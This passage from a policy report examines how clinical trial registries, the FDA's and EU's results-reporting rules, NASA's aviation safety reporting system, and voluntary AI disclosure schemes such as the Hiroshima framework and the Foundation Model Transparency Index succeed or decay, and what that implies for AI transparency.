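| Merck | 120 of 132 (91%) | 1 of 184 (under 1%) |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 53 of 104 (51%) | 48 of 232 (21%) |
| Pfizer | 22 of 75 (29%) | 32 of 299 (11%) |
| Lilly | 3 of 96 (3%) | 3 of 232 (1%) |

The editors had warned in May that they would treat such entries as inadequate, and Merck corrected 119 of its 120. GlaxoSmithKline corrected only 6 of its 53, and its percentage improved mainly because it added over a hundred proper entries. Pfizer corrected 4 inadequate entries and created 14 new ones. It was too early to know whether editors would reject trials with inadequate entries.

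The primary outcome was harder to get. The editors required it, but the registry's form made it optional, and companies left it blank for 24% of the 2,670 trials they registered that summer. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of its 224 trials. Novartis did so for 8 of 239, and its 231 blanks were most of the 376 left by the twenty biggest drug companies.

Many of the completed boxes were also too vague to be much use. In a sample from the ten biggest companies, 31% of entries gave both a specific measure and when researchers would take it, such as deaths within 30 days. Some others gave only "tolerability". The ten companies had filled in the box for about two thirds of their trials, so only about a fifth of their new registrations (0.67 × 0.31) stated the outcome clearly enough for a reader to check it against the eventual paper.

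Journals also continued to publish unregistered trials, as Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018) noted in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Sponsors had registered 698 of them in advance, but 750 led to journal articles, so journals published at least 52 that broke the editors' rule. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 698 must have gone unpublished.

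### Why the gate stops at registration

When a trial starts, nobody knows how it will turn out, so most sponsors want to keep the option of publishing it. Suppose a company values a paper in a leading journal at $100,000, thinks there is a 60% chance it will want to publish, and expects half of editors to check for registration. Registering is then worth $30,000 to the company (0.6 × 0.5 × 100,000) and takes a few hours. If the drug has failed two years later and the company would rather not publish, the journal can't press it to report the results by threatening to reject a paper, even though this is when other researchers most need them. Companies can lose their incentive to disclose once they know the results, which is also the main argument for asking AI developers to register tests before running them.

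Even researchers who wanted to publish had a reason to keep detailed results off the registry, because journals prefer findings that haven't been published before. In 2007 the editors said that posting a table or an abstract of under 500 words in a registry would not count as earlier publication, but Laine and colleagues warned that posting anything more detailed might. In the California sample, 69% of trials led to an article, but only 46% had results in the registry.

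Drug approval is a stronger gate for results. A company that applies to sell a drug in the United States must certify that it has followed the registration and reporting rules, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. Zou and colleagues examined 142 trials behind 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. Of the 101 trials that predated a stricter 2007 law, 64% were in the registry and 10% had results there. All 41 later trials were in the registry and had results there.

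That result comes from successful applications, where the company had the most to lose. A drug that its maker abandons halfway never reaches the gate, and its trials are the most likely to go unreported. The gate also seems better at getting results posted eventually than on time. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took more than a year on average to post results. Some of those delays were probably legal, since a company can postpone reporting while it seeks approval.

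### The legal duty to report results

The 2007 law, the FDA Amendments Act, required sponsors to submit results for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the first small safety studies. Results are due within a year of the trial's primary completion, which is when researchers take the last patient's final measurement for the primary outcome. For years sponsors disagreed about which trials the law covered. The government settled this in a regulation that took effect in January 2017, and the first trials under the clearer rules were due to report a year later.

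*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) cites two earlier estimates. A 2012 study found that 22% of trials had reported results, and a 2015 study found that 13% had reported on time and 38% at any point. Both studies included trials that the law did not cover, so compliance may have been higher than these estimates.

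DeVito and colleagues applied the new definition to the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% and at any point for 64%. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. The median time to submit results was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline, which means many sponsors missed it narrowly.

The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of studies very likely to fall under the duty had no results, compared with 36% in the 2019 data. The drop may be real, since Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) write in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* that companies are improving every year and that universities are improving too but lag behind. However, the two percentages may cover rather different sets of trials. The FDA can use confidential information to decide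 which trials the law covers, and it did not disclose what period it had examined, as King & Spalding points out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

People also disagree about why sponsors don't report. Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results and said they should publish regardless of the effect on their share price. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it is. They are lawyers who advise on FDA rules, so they have some reason to be charitable to sponsors, but much of the evidence supports them. The odds of reporting were about 17 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest, which suggests that having staff who report regularly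 helps. The US government's own trials had the worst on-time record, at 31%, even though government agencies have no share price to protect.

One finding fits Makary's explanation better. Companies were more likely than other sponsors to report by the deadline, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. A competent company that still hasn't reported after a long delay may have chosen not to.

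### Fines that nobody has paid

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 for each day that results are late. It first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal notice if the sponsor doesn't respond, and then seeks a fine. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal ones since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold. McDermott reports that the agency had not imposed any fines. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

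A fine for a full year's delay could reach $3.65 million, so even a 1% chance of one would cost a sponsor $36,500 on average. In the filing inequality, the fine F is large, but its probability p has been so close to zero that the expected fine pF hardly matters. The FDA has sent about 18 preliminary notices a year, while DeVito and colleagues counted 1,523 overdue trials in 2019. A sponsor with an overdue trial therefore had roughly a 1% chance each year of getting a notice, and could still avoid a fine by submitting its results after receiving one.

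Califf and colleagues, who include a former head of the agency, say the notices have been very effective for the trials that receive them. This is the FDA's own assessment, but it is plausible, because a busy sponsor who receives a notice about one trial knows exactly what to do. If it is right, the FDA could probably achieve more by sending many more notices than by raising the maximum fine. The agency says it puts the riskiest cases first and must gather evidence that the law covers a trial before acting. Its preliminary estimate is that the law covered fewer than 15% of the studies registered between 2017 and early 2023.

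On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, roughly nine times as many recipients as it had sent preliminary notices in 13 years. The messages asked for voluntary compliance and came before any formal step. Recipients averaged only about 1.4 trials each on the list, so most were probably not habitual offenders. A reminder should help those who forgot or didn't know about the rule, and lawyers quoted in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) said both problems were common.

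Nobody appears to have published how many recipients then posted their results. Makary had left the agency by June, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. Two letters is little follow-up to 2,200 messages, unless nearly every recipient complied.

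The FDA could have measured the effect of its messages cheaply by messaging a random half of the sponsors first and comparing the two groups three months later. It could still publish the list of trials so that anyone can check how many now have results.

### Europe's new registry

A European Union regulation that took effect in 2022 requires sponsors to post results on a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), within a year of a trial's end, or six months for trials in children. They must also post a summary that a layperson can understand. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the system, and national regulators can punish sponsors who don't comply.

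Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, describes a 2026 study of the first 234 trials due to report. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, leaving 98 without full results. Twenty health groups break down those 98 in a letter organised by Health Action International (2026). Forty-seven had no scientific results document, and 4 lacked only the lay summary. For the other 47, the sponsor had uploaded a document that left out the number of participants, data on the main outcomes, or both. Bruckner, who led the study, said researchers could upload "literally any junk in PDF format". Some of the 47 documents included a statement that nobody had analysed the results.

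The same 234 trials had more than 99% of the expected registration data, according to STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results*. Sponsors apply through CTIS for permission to run a trial, so an incomplete entry can delay that permission. By the time results are due, they already have permission and have finished the trial.

These were the first trials to finish under the new system, and sponsors may do better once they are used to it. But CTIS already lists more than 8,400 trials that will eventually have to report, and if the rate stays the same, about 4,200 of them would miss the deadline.

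EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (July 2026) promised more guidance and said that the system now emails reminders directly to users. By the end of the year, EMA's quarterly reports are also to include the number of trials with a results summary. Sponsors had uploaded a scientific results document for 187 of the 234 trials (80%) but had met the full requirement for only 136 (58%), so a count of uploads would hide much of the problem and could reward sponsors for filing an empty document.

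Fines are rare in Europe too, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). In an older survey, RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, most countries that had set a maximum penalty put it between €25,000 and €50,000. In June 2026, the German health group BUKO Pharma-Kampagne (2026) asked its national regulator what it had done to punish violations and whether it checked the contents of results documents.

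### Naming late sponsors

Because regulators have punished few sponsors, outsiders have tried to embarrass sponsors into reporting. The University of Oxford's TrialsTracker, launched in early 2018, copies data from ClinicalTrials.gov and works out which trials the law covers and when their results are due. It lists every overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late, and ranks sponsors by how much they have reported. The calculation uses dates that sponsors entered at registration and are legally responsible for keeping accurate, so they have little ground to complain if a date is wrong.

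The evidence that naming late filers works is mixed. In the United States, the share of results reported on time didn't rise between July 2018 and September 2019, although the tracker was running throughout. DeVito and colleagues, who built the tracker, think that compliance will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines, and that public audit may help in the meantime.

Oxford also built a tracker for Europe's older trials register. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) introduced the tracker and found that sponsors had not reported results for about half of the trials that were due. By May 2021, large universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors across Europe had reported 55% of theirs, but those in Britain had reported 94%. The tracker covered all these countries, so naming alone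 can't explain the difference. Something in Britain must have made universities care more about their ranking, or given them more help to improve it.

In October 2020, thirty British universities had failed to post results for 90% of their completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. American law required results for only four of the trials that were due. The universities seem to have put their effort into the register where they had a duty to report and where people were checking, so greater enthusiasm for transparency doesn't fully explain their reporting there.

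Regulators themselves can also use a list of late sponsors. For the older European register, the EMA gave national regulators lists of overdue trials, and officials contacted the sponsors. According to RAPS, this improved reporting, which is consistent with the FDA's experience with individual notices.

An outside monitor can decay like any other registry. The American tracker had no updates from February 2024 to March 2025. Bennett Institute's *The FDAAA TrialsTracker is Back Online!* (2025) explains that the grant had run out and the software was outdated. A redesign of ClinicalTrials.gov had also broken the program that collected information on results awaiting review. The Oxford team eventually fixed the tracker between funded projects. It was working again in November 2026, but Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* still asked visitors for money and noted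 that the FDA did not publicly track compliance. The regulator already has the data, so it could cheaply publish a similar list itself rather than depend on university researchers' spare time.

### What makes a gate strong

The journals' gate worked partly because the editors themselves wanted trials registered, since hidden trials made the papers they published misleading. It also helped that the journals acted together. If one journal had made the rule alone, researchers could have sent unregistered trials to a rival.

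Checking was also easy, since an editor could look up an entry and its date in a few minutes without having to prove anything in court. But an editor who checks quickly may confirm that an entry exists without noticing that it contains only "investigational drug". The easiest improvement is for the registry's software to reject blank fields. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the answers, at least for a sample of entries.

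The third strength was that a sponsor who missed the deadline suffered a definite loss that was hard to reverse. If a new trial enrolled its first patient before it was registered, registering it later did not satisfy the rule. By contrast, a sponsor who is late with results can submit them at any time and has never had to pay a penalty for the delay, so it has little reason to submit them soon.

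A regulator or research funder could refuse to approve or pay for a sponsor's next trial until the sponsor has posted any overdue results. The 2007 law already allows the government to withhold federal research money from sponsors who break the rules. The check could be as simple as searching a list like TrialsTracker's, and the delay would affect the sponsor immediately. This gate wouldn't work on a company that has closed or plans no more trials, and refusing approval could make patients wait for a promising treatment because of overdue paperwork from an earlier trial. Withholding the final instalment of a grant until the results are public would avoid that harm, but it would work only for trials that depend on grants.

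## How aviation gets people to report their own failures

Near misses are harder to get into a registry than clinical trials, because often only the people who caused a near miss know about it. A journal editor can look up whether a company registered its trial. But a pilot who descends too early, notices and climbs again may land without anyone on the ground knowing about the mistake.

A company that describes its product has little exposure (e in the filing inequality), since it advertises many of the same facts. A pilot who reports a mistake risks a fine, a suspended licence or trouble with an employer, and the report mostly benefits other pilots, who can avoid the same mistake. Staying silent is also safe, because people don't notice a missing report about an event they never heard of. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard traces aviation incident schemes back to the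 early 1940s and says they produced less than people hoped, mainly because contributors hesitated to describe their errors to an authority that could punish them.

### Why NASA runs the system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

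The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in spring 1975. It offered a limited waiver of penalties and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. After six months it had received no reports, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) traces part of the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. Pilots and others who had cooperated with that study believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data.

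The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA already studied human error in flight and had no power to fine anyone or suspend a licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and Billings, who helped design it, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. The FAA had offered a waiver in 1975 too, so the change of operator probably made much of the difference. But the FAA had also won over the main pilots' and controllers' organisations, partly by agreeing to keep airlines' names out of the database.

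The FAA still funds the system, which makes sense because it uses the findings and only it can waive its own penalties. NASA hires a contractor to process the reports and bars the analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. This keeps reporters' names from the FAA, but it doesn't protect the system if the FAA stops funding it.

### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. Filing takes about half an hour. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA forwards it with the reporter's name to the authorities that investigate such cases.

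According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. They remove anything that could identify a person or company. The reporter's name is on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. NASA eventually destroys the original report, so the reporter has the only proof of filing it.

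The strip becomes useful if the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as radar or another pilot. The FAA can still record a violation, but under the rules in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspension if the person filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown a lack of competence, and must be the person's first in five years. The authorities can read these conditions strictly. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction* describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that an airman's conduct was not deliberate but held that it was not inadvertent either.

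Suppose a pilot sees a 5% chance that the FAA will find out about a mistake, and would lose $20,000 in pay during a suspension. Filing a report is then worth $1,000 (0.05 × 20,000), which easily justifies the half hour it takes. If the pilot is certain that nobody noticed, the waiver is worth nothing. The waiver therefore works best when the regulator has other ways of discovering mistakes. Some people file without needing it, though. AOPA reported in 2018 that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with breaking a rule.

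When analysts spot an urgent hazard, they send an alert, with names removed, to whoever can fix it. NASA can't order anyone to act, but *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021) gives examples of alerts that led to action. After a crew found that an arrival chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 3,000, the publisher issued a correction. After a pilot reported that the wings of an aircraft with add-on wingtips had oscillated in light turbulence, the FAA found about 40 similar incidents and started a formal safety review.

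Reporters also hear back. When Reynard was director, each reporter received the stamped strip, a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the system's latest newsletter, sometimes with a personal note from the analyst. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

### A hundred thousand reports a year

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, and by April 2026 the monthly total generally exceeded 10,000. NASA's *Supporting Statement* gave an upper planning estimate of 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 (85%) from their own internal reporting schemes. Forwarding lets people write one report for two readers, as the tick-box on the Arms Trade Treaty form does. Much of the growth may therefore come from better data transfer rather than greater willingness to report failures.

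Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report at the upper estimate. In 2018 the contractor had 28 full-time and part-time staff, and the outgoing director, Linda Connell, said funding had been flat since 1997. Staff read every report but analyse only a selection in depth. About 7% of reports reached the public database in 2018, down from the 20% that an earlier InvestigateWest article gave for full processing. Staff at the US vulnerability database, by contrast, tried to analyse every entry and fell far behind.

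### Why accidents go elsewhere

Airlines and pilots must report accidents to the NTSB, which investigates them, even if they also file a report with NASA. The legal definition of an accident covers deaths, serious injuries and substantial damage to an aircraft. Such events are hard to hide, so investigators can learn about them without offering confidentiality. They need names because they have to interview witnesses and examine the wreckage.

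Near misses give investigators more cases to study than accidents do, and the people involved are alive to explain them. Reynard argued that compulsory reports may be more numerous but tend to be superficial, whereas volunteers explain why something happened. He directed a voluntary system and so had an interest in saying this, but the argument is plausible. Even if the law requires a report, it can hardly make a pilot admit that fatigue or embarrassment affected a decision nobody else saw.

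Mixing the two systems would weaken both. If NASA promised confidentiality for accidents, people could use it to keep evidence from investigators. Pilots would also have less reason to trust NASA with reports of near misses if investigators could search the confidential files.

### What the reports can't measure

A few detailed reports can establish that a runway sign is confusing, but, like the FDA's reports of drug side effects, they can't show how often the problem occurs. Even a complete count of errors wouldn't give a rate without a count of flights or flying hours, as the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains.

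Changes in the number of reports can therefore be a misleading guide to how often people make mistakes. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic grounded flights. Air traffic controllers' share of reports jumped from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, after NASA began receiving copies of reports from a new controllers' programme.

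Individual reports can also be wrong. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. It recommends using the reports to find hazards for further study and generally advises against using them to measure trends.

### Does confidentiality protect the careless?

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. In 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but the waiver had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the combined total. At the time, the waiver protected everyone involved in an incident if one person filed a report. Bond said that at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also argued that the FAA already knew about most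 of the problems in the reports.

The pilots' and controllers' organisations admitted that some people abused the waiver but thought the information was worth it. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the agency did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report, which was an administrative failure rather than a flaw in the idea of immunity.

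They compromised on a narrower waiver, which took effect that July. The current version protects only people who filed a report themselves. Reporting still increased. NASA had received about 16,000 reports in the system's first three years, but after the change it received an average of roughly 17,000 a year, bringing the total to more than 297,000 by the mid-1990s. The broader waiver clearly wasn't essential, though the increase doesn't show that the waiver was unimportant, because air traffic had grown and more people knew about the system.

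The best reply to Bond is that the protection doesn't extend to serious harm. It excludes accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. The FAA can also investigate anything it learns about from another source. A careless pilot does keep flying after a near miss that nobody else saw, but without the system the FAA wouldn't have known about that near miss either.

A more lasting drawback of confidentiality is that passengers can't use the database to find out which airline makes the most mistakes, because analysts remove the airlines' names. NASA (2021) says the system is not meant for whistleblowing or accountability. To collect information about hazards, it gives up the comparison between organisations that most transparency registries exist to provide.

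### Hospitals and missing answers

Hospitals also adopted incident reporting, with less convincing results. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, checked how much harm these systems captured. Doctors had already searched the medical records of a sample of older and disabled patients for harm caused by their care. The inspectors asked the hospitals whether staff had reported those events, and found that the hospitals' systems had captured about 14% of them.

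Fear seems to be only part of the explanation. According to hospital administrators, staff did not think 62% of the events needed reporting, and another 25% were events they usually reported but had missed this time. A nurse may see a bad reaction to a drug as an expected complication, while a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude knows which rule was broken. The inspector general recommended giving hospitals a list of events to report, which would help with confusion but not with fear of blame.

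Nobody has an independent list of near misses in the air to check NASA's reports against, so the 14% figure doesn't prove that hospitals do worse than aviation.

There is better evidence that hospital staff want replies to their reports. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals. Both groups cited lack of feedback more often than any other barrier (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses). A survey can't show how many more reports they would have filed if someone had replied, but the result supports Reynard's view that silence discourages people. Hospital reports also usually go to the reporter's own employer, so staff have no equivalent of NASA between them and their managers.

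### Which conditions AI shares

Near-miss reporting could help in AI for some of the same reasons it helps in aviation. Engineers and customers can notice a failure before it causes serious harm. Many companies also build products on the same few models, so a warning about one model could help thousands of users, much as a warning about one type of aircraft helps every airline that flies it. But developers replace models far more often than airlines replace aircraft, so a warning that takes a year to publish may be of little use.

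The FAA's main incentive would be hard to copy for AI. The FAA can offer to let pilots keep their licences because it issues them, but AI engineers don't need a licence. They are more likely to worry about losing their jobs, and their employers about being sued. A regulator's promise not to impose a fine would not remove either risk.

AI regulators also have fewer independent sources of information. The FAA can learn of a pilot's mistake from radar, controllers or other crews, which is why the waiver is worth having. The best evidence of an AI failure during internal testing is usually in the developer's own logs. Unless a regulator can inspect those logs or hear from employees, a developer that keeps quiet has little to fear and so little reason to want protection.

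Keeping reports anonymous would also be harder. Hundreds of crews might have misread the same chart, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a detailed account of a failure could identify the company without naming it. A registry's operator could publish a short description of the hazard straight away and share the details only with other developers, but the public would then learn less about each company.

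## What AI companies have disclosed voluntarily so far

Governments and researchers have been asking AI companies to disclose information voluntarily since 2023, long enough for some of the problems seen in older registries to appear. The scheme most like a registry is the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which the OECD runs for the G7. Organisations that develop or use advanced AI report on how they follow a G7 code of conduct, and the OECD publishes the reports on its website.

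The first form, launched in February 2025, had 39 questions on topics such as risk assessment, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. According to the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that a filer comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they don't check the substance of the answers. Filers must report at least every 12 months, and the OECD may remove those that miss this deadline from its public list of participants.

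### Who filed a second time

By the end of 2025, 25 organisations had filed reports, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a Korean preparatory school. In May 2026 the OECD launched a lighter form, version 2.0, with different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. By 30 November it listed 35 reports on the new form, 31 of which it had published on 2 October.

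The number of reports rose by 40%, but only 16 of the 25 original filers (64%) had returned. Of the other nine, Amazon, ABEJA and Milestone had first filed in October or November 2025, so their next reports were less than two months overdue. TELUS Digital didn't file a new report, but its parent company did. The latest reports from the remaining five (SoftBank, Preferred Networks, AI21 Labs, KYP.ai and West Lake) were more than 19 months old.

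The OECD was also late, publishing no reports between 29 December 2025 and 2 October 2026. Every report from the spring of 2025 was therefore well over a year old before an update appeared. Sixteen of the new reports are labelled "Q2 2026". If that is when the organisations submitted them, publication took at least three months. The OECD still lists the old reports with their dates but, unlike the LEI system, doesn't mark overdue ones as lapsed.

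Pledges to file have also become less reliable. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that pledged to file when the framework launched in 2025. All 13 did, 12 of them by the end of that April. When the new form came out, the OECD (2026) named about 56 organisations that had promised to use it. Six months later, 21 of them (38%) had done so. Previous filers kept their promise far more often (11 of 16) than newcomers (10 of 40). The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the others, including the French developer Mistral, may still file.

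### Did the lighter form work?

The American greenhouse gas registry lost most of its filers around the time it introduced a stricter form. The Hiroshima framework made its form shorter and easier and gained filers, which is consistent with a trade-off between strictness and participation. But encouragement from the host government may have mattered as much as the shorter form. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, and the OECD launched the form in Paris while France held the G7 presidency. The first round had nine filers from Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, and none from France.

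Few of the newcomers develop large models. The main exception is Cohere, a Canadian company. The newcomers also include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Meta and xAI have never filed. Neither have Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, though the rules on eligible countries probably exclude them.

A lighter form can still be rigorous. Giving each kind of organisation its own questions could also address the main weakness of the first round, which was that answers were hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 first-round reports and found that they ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Anthropic's had 10 pages and Microsoft's 60. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, one concentrated on particular models, and the other ten mixed the two. A customer choosing between two suppliers might therefore be comparing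 one supplier's company-wide practices with another's practices for a particular model.

Many questions asked whether an organisation did something, so filers could answer in general terms. Most filers did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and few gave figures such as error rates. About a third relied heavily on links, sometimes instead of an answer. Links save filers work, but if a filer later edits the linked page, readers can no longer see what it reported that year.

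Some filers may prefer not to be compared. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed 11 filers for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. When the researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo, several participants strongly objected, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They feared that rankings would discourage participation and reward companies for performing well on paper. This fear is reasonable, but without comparisons, a company with good practices gets little more credit than one that only describes its practices well.

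### Scores that rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions. For example, a company gets one point for stating how much energy it used in the final training run. Two researchers score each answer separately and settle any disagreements. The company can then contest its score or supply more information, which raised scores by an average of about 10 points in 2025.

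The table draws on Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who prepared the reports | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers, from public information | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. The companies wrote their own reports for the first time and, on average, disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 of the 100 questions. This suggests that many companies had been willing to disclose more, but nobody had specifically asked them.

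The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because four of the 13 companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index. They averaged only 21.5, while the other nine averaged 49, so the newcomers account for about half of the fall.

The researchers also changed most of the 100 questions, keeping 9 the same, revising 36 and adding 55 new ones. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Even a single company's scores from the two editions therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

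Among the nine companies in both editions, the median change was a drop of five or six points, which the new questions could easily explain. The differences between companies are harder to explain that way. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered its score, but Anthropic also stopped writing its own and lost only five points.

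The best evidence of decay is that companies have stopped publishing some information they used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of these in 2025. Only about half the companies described the stages of training and their purpose, fewer than in earlier editions.

Participation fell as well. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write reports, compared with 30% in 2025. The two percentages cover different groups, because the researchers contacted more companies in 2025, including several Chinese ones. But all seven companies that agreed in 2025 had also taken part in 2024. The index gained no new participants and kept half of the 14 from 2024, a smaller share than the Hiroshima framework's 64%.

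The index also allows a rough estimate of the share of model developers that take part in that framework. Wan and colleagues name 17 developers outside China that they either scored or invited without success. Six of the 17 filed Hiroshima reports in the first round, and five filed on the new form. Coverage of model developers has therefore hardly changed, even though the total number of reports rose by 40%.

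### Model documentation and promises to the White House

Developers usually publish a document with each major model, often called a model card or system card. Free Systems' *Model Cards* collects 28 of these from nine developers, dated April 2025 to September 2026. All nine, including xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, published at least one in 2026, so the practice has continued. But a collection of published documents can't show which models were released without one.

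Many of the documents also leave out basic facts. Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, but only four met the index's standard for publishing risk tests at the time of release. Some of the other nine may have published risk tests late or in too little detail.

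Each company chooses its own format and place of publication, so outsiders have to assemble the record themselves. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess what 13 companies disclosed about their models' effects.

Outsiders also had to work out whether companies had kept their promises to the Biden White House. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

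A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and Apple had been a signatory for only five months. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories. For instance, companies that mostly use other developers' models have few of their own to protect.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they protected their weights. The two studies cover different companies and use different standards, but Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of the new disclosures. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the companies' commitments, so nobody was asking these questions every year.

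Companies made separate safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which included setting limits on the risk they would accept. Wang and colleagues did not score these commitments. In the 2025 index, 7 of 13 companies disclosed such limits, though not all 13 had made the Seoul commitments.

### Testing the companies' reasons

The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This suggests that transparency suits such companies, although one of the companies that declined to write a report said it wasn't appropriate for them. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask about the training data. Most people who use a chatbot at home have no such reason, so companies that depend on them benefit less from disclosure.

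Another company said its team was too busy. Answering 100 questions in four to six weeks takes work, and Bogen and colleagues found that small companies struggled even with the Hiroshima form. But workload is a weaker explanation for large companies. Microsoft declined to take part in the index in 2025, the same year it wrote 60 pages for the OECD. Companies in the index are expected to give specific facts about one model, whereas the OECD let filers decide how much to reveal, so Microsoft may have been more concerned about what it would have to disclose than about the effort.

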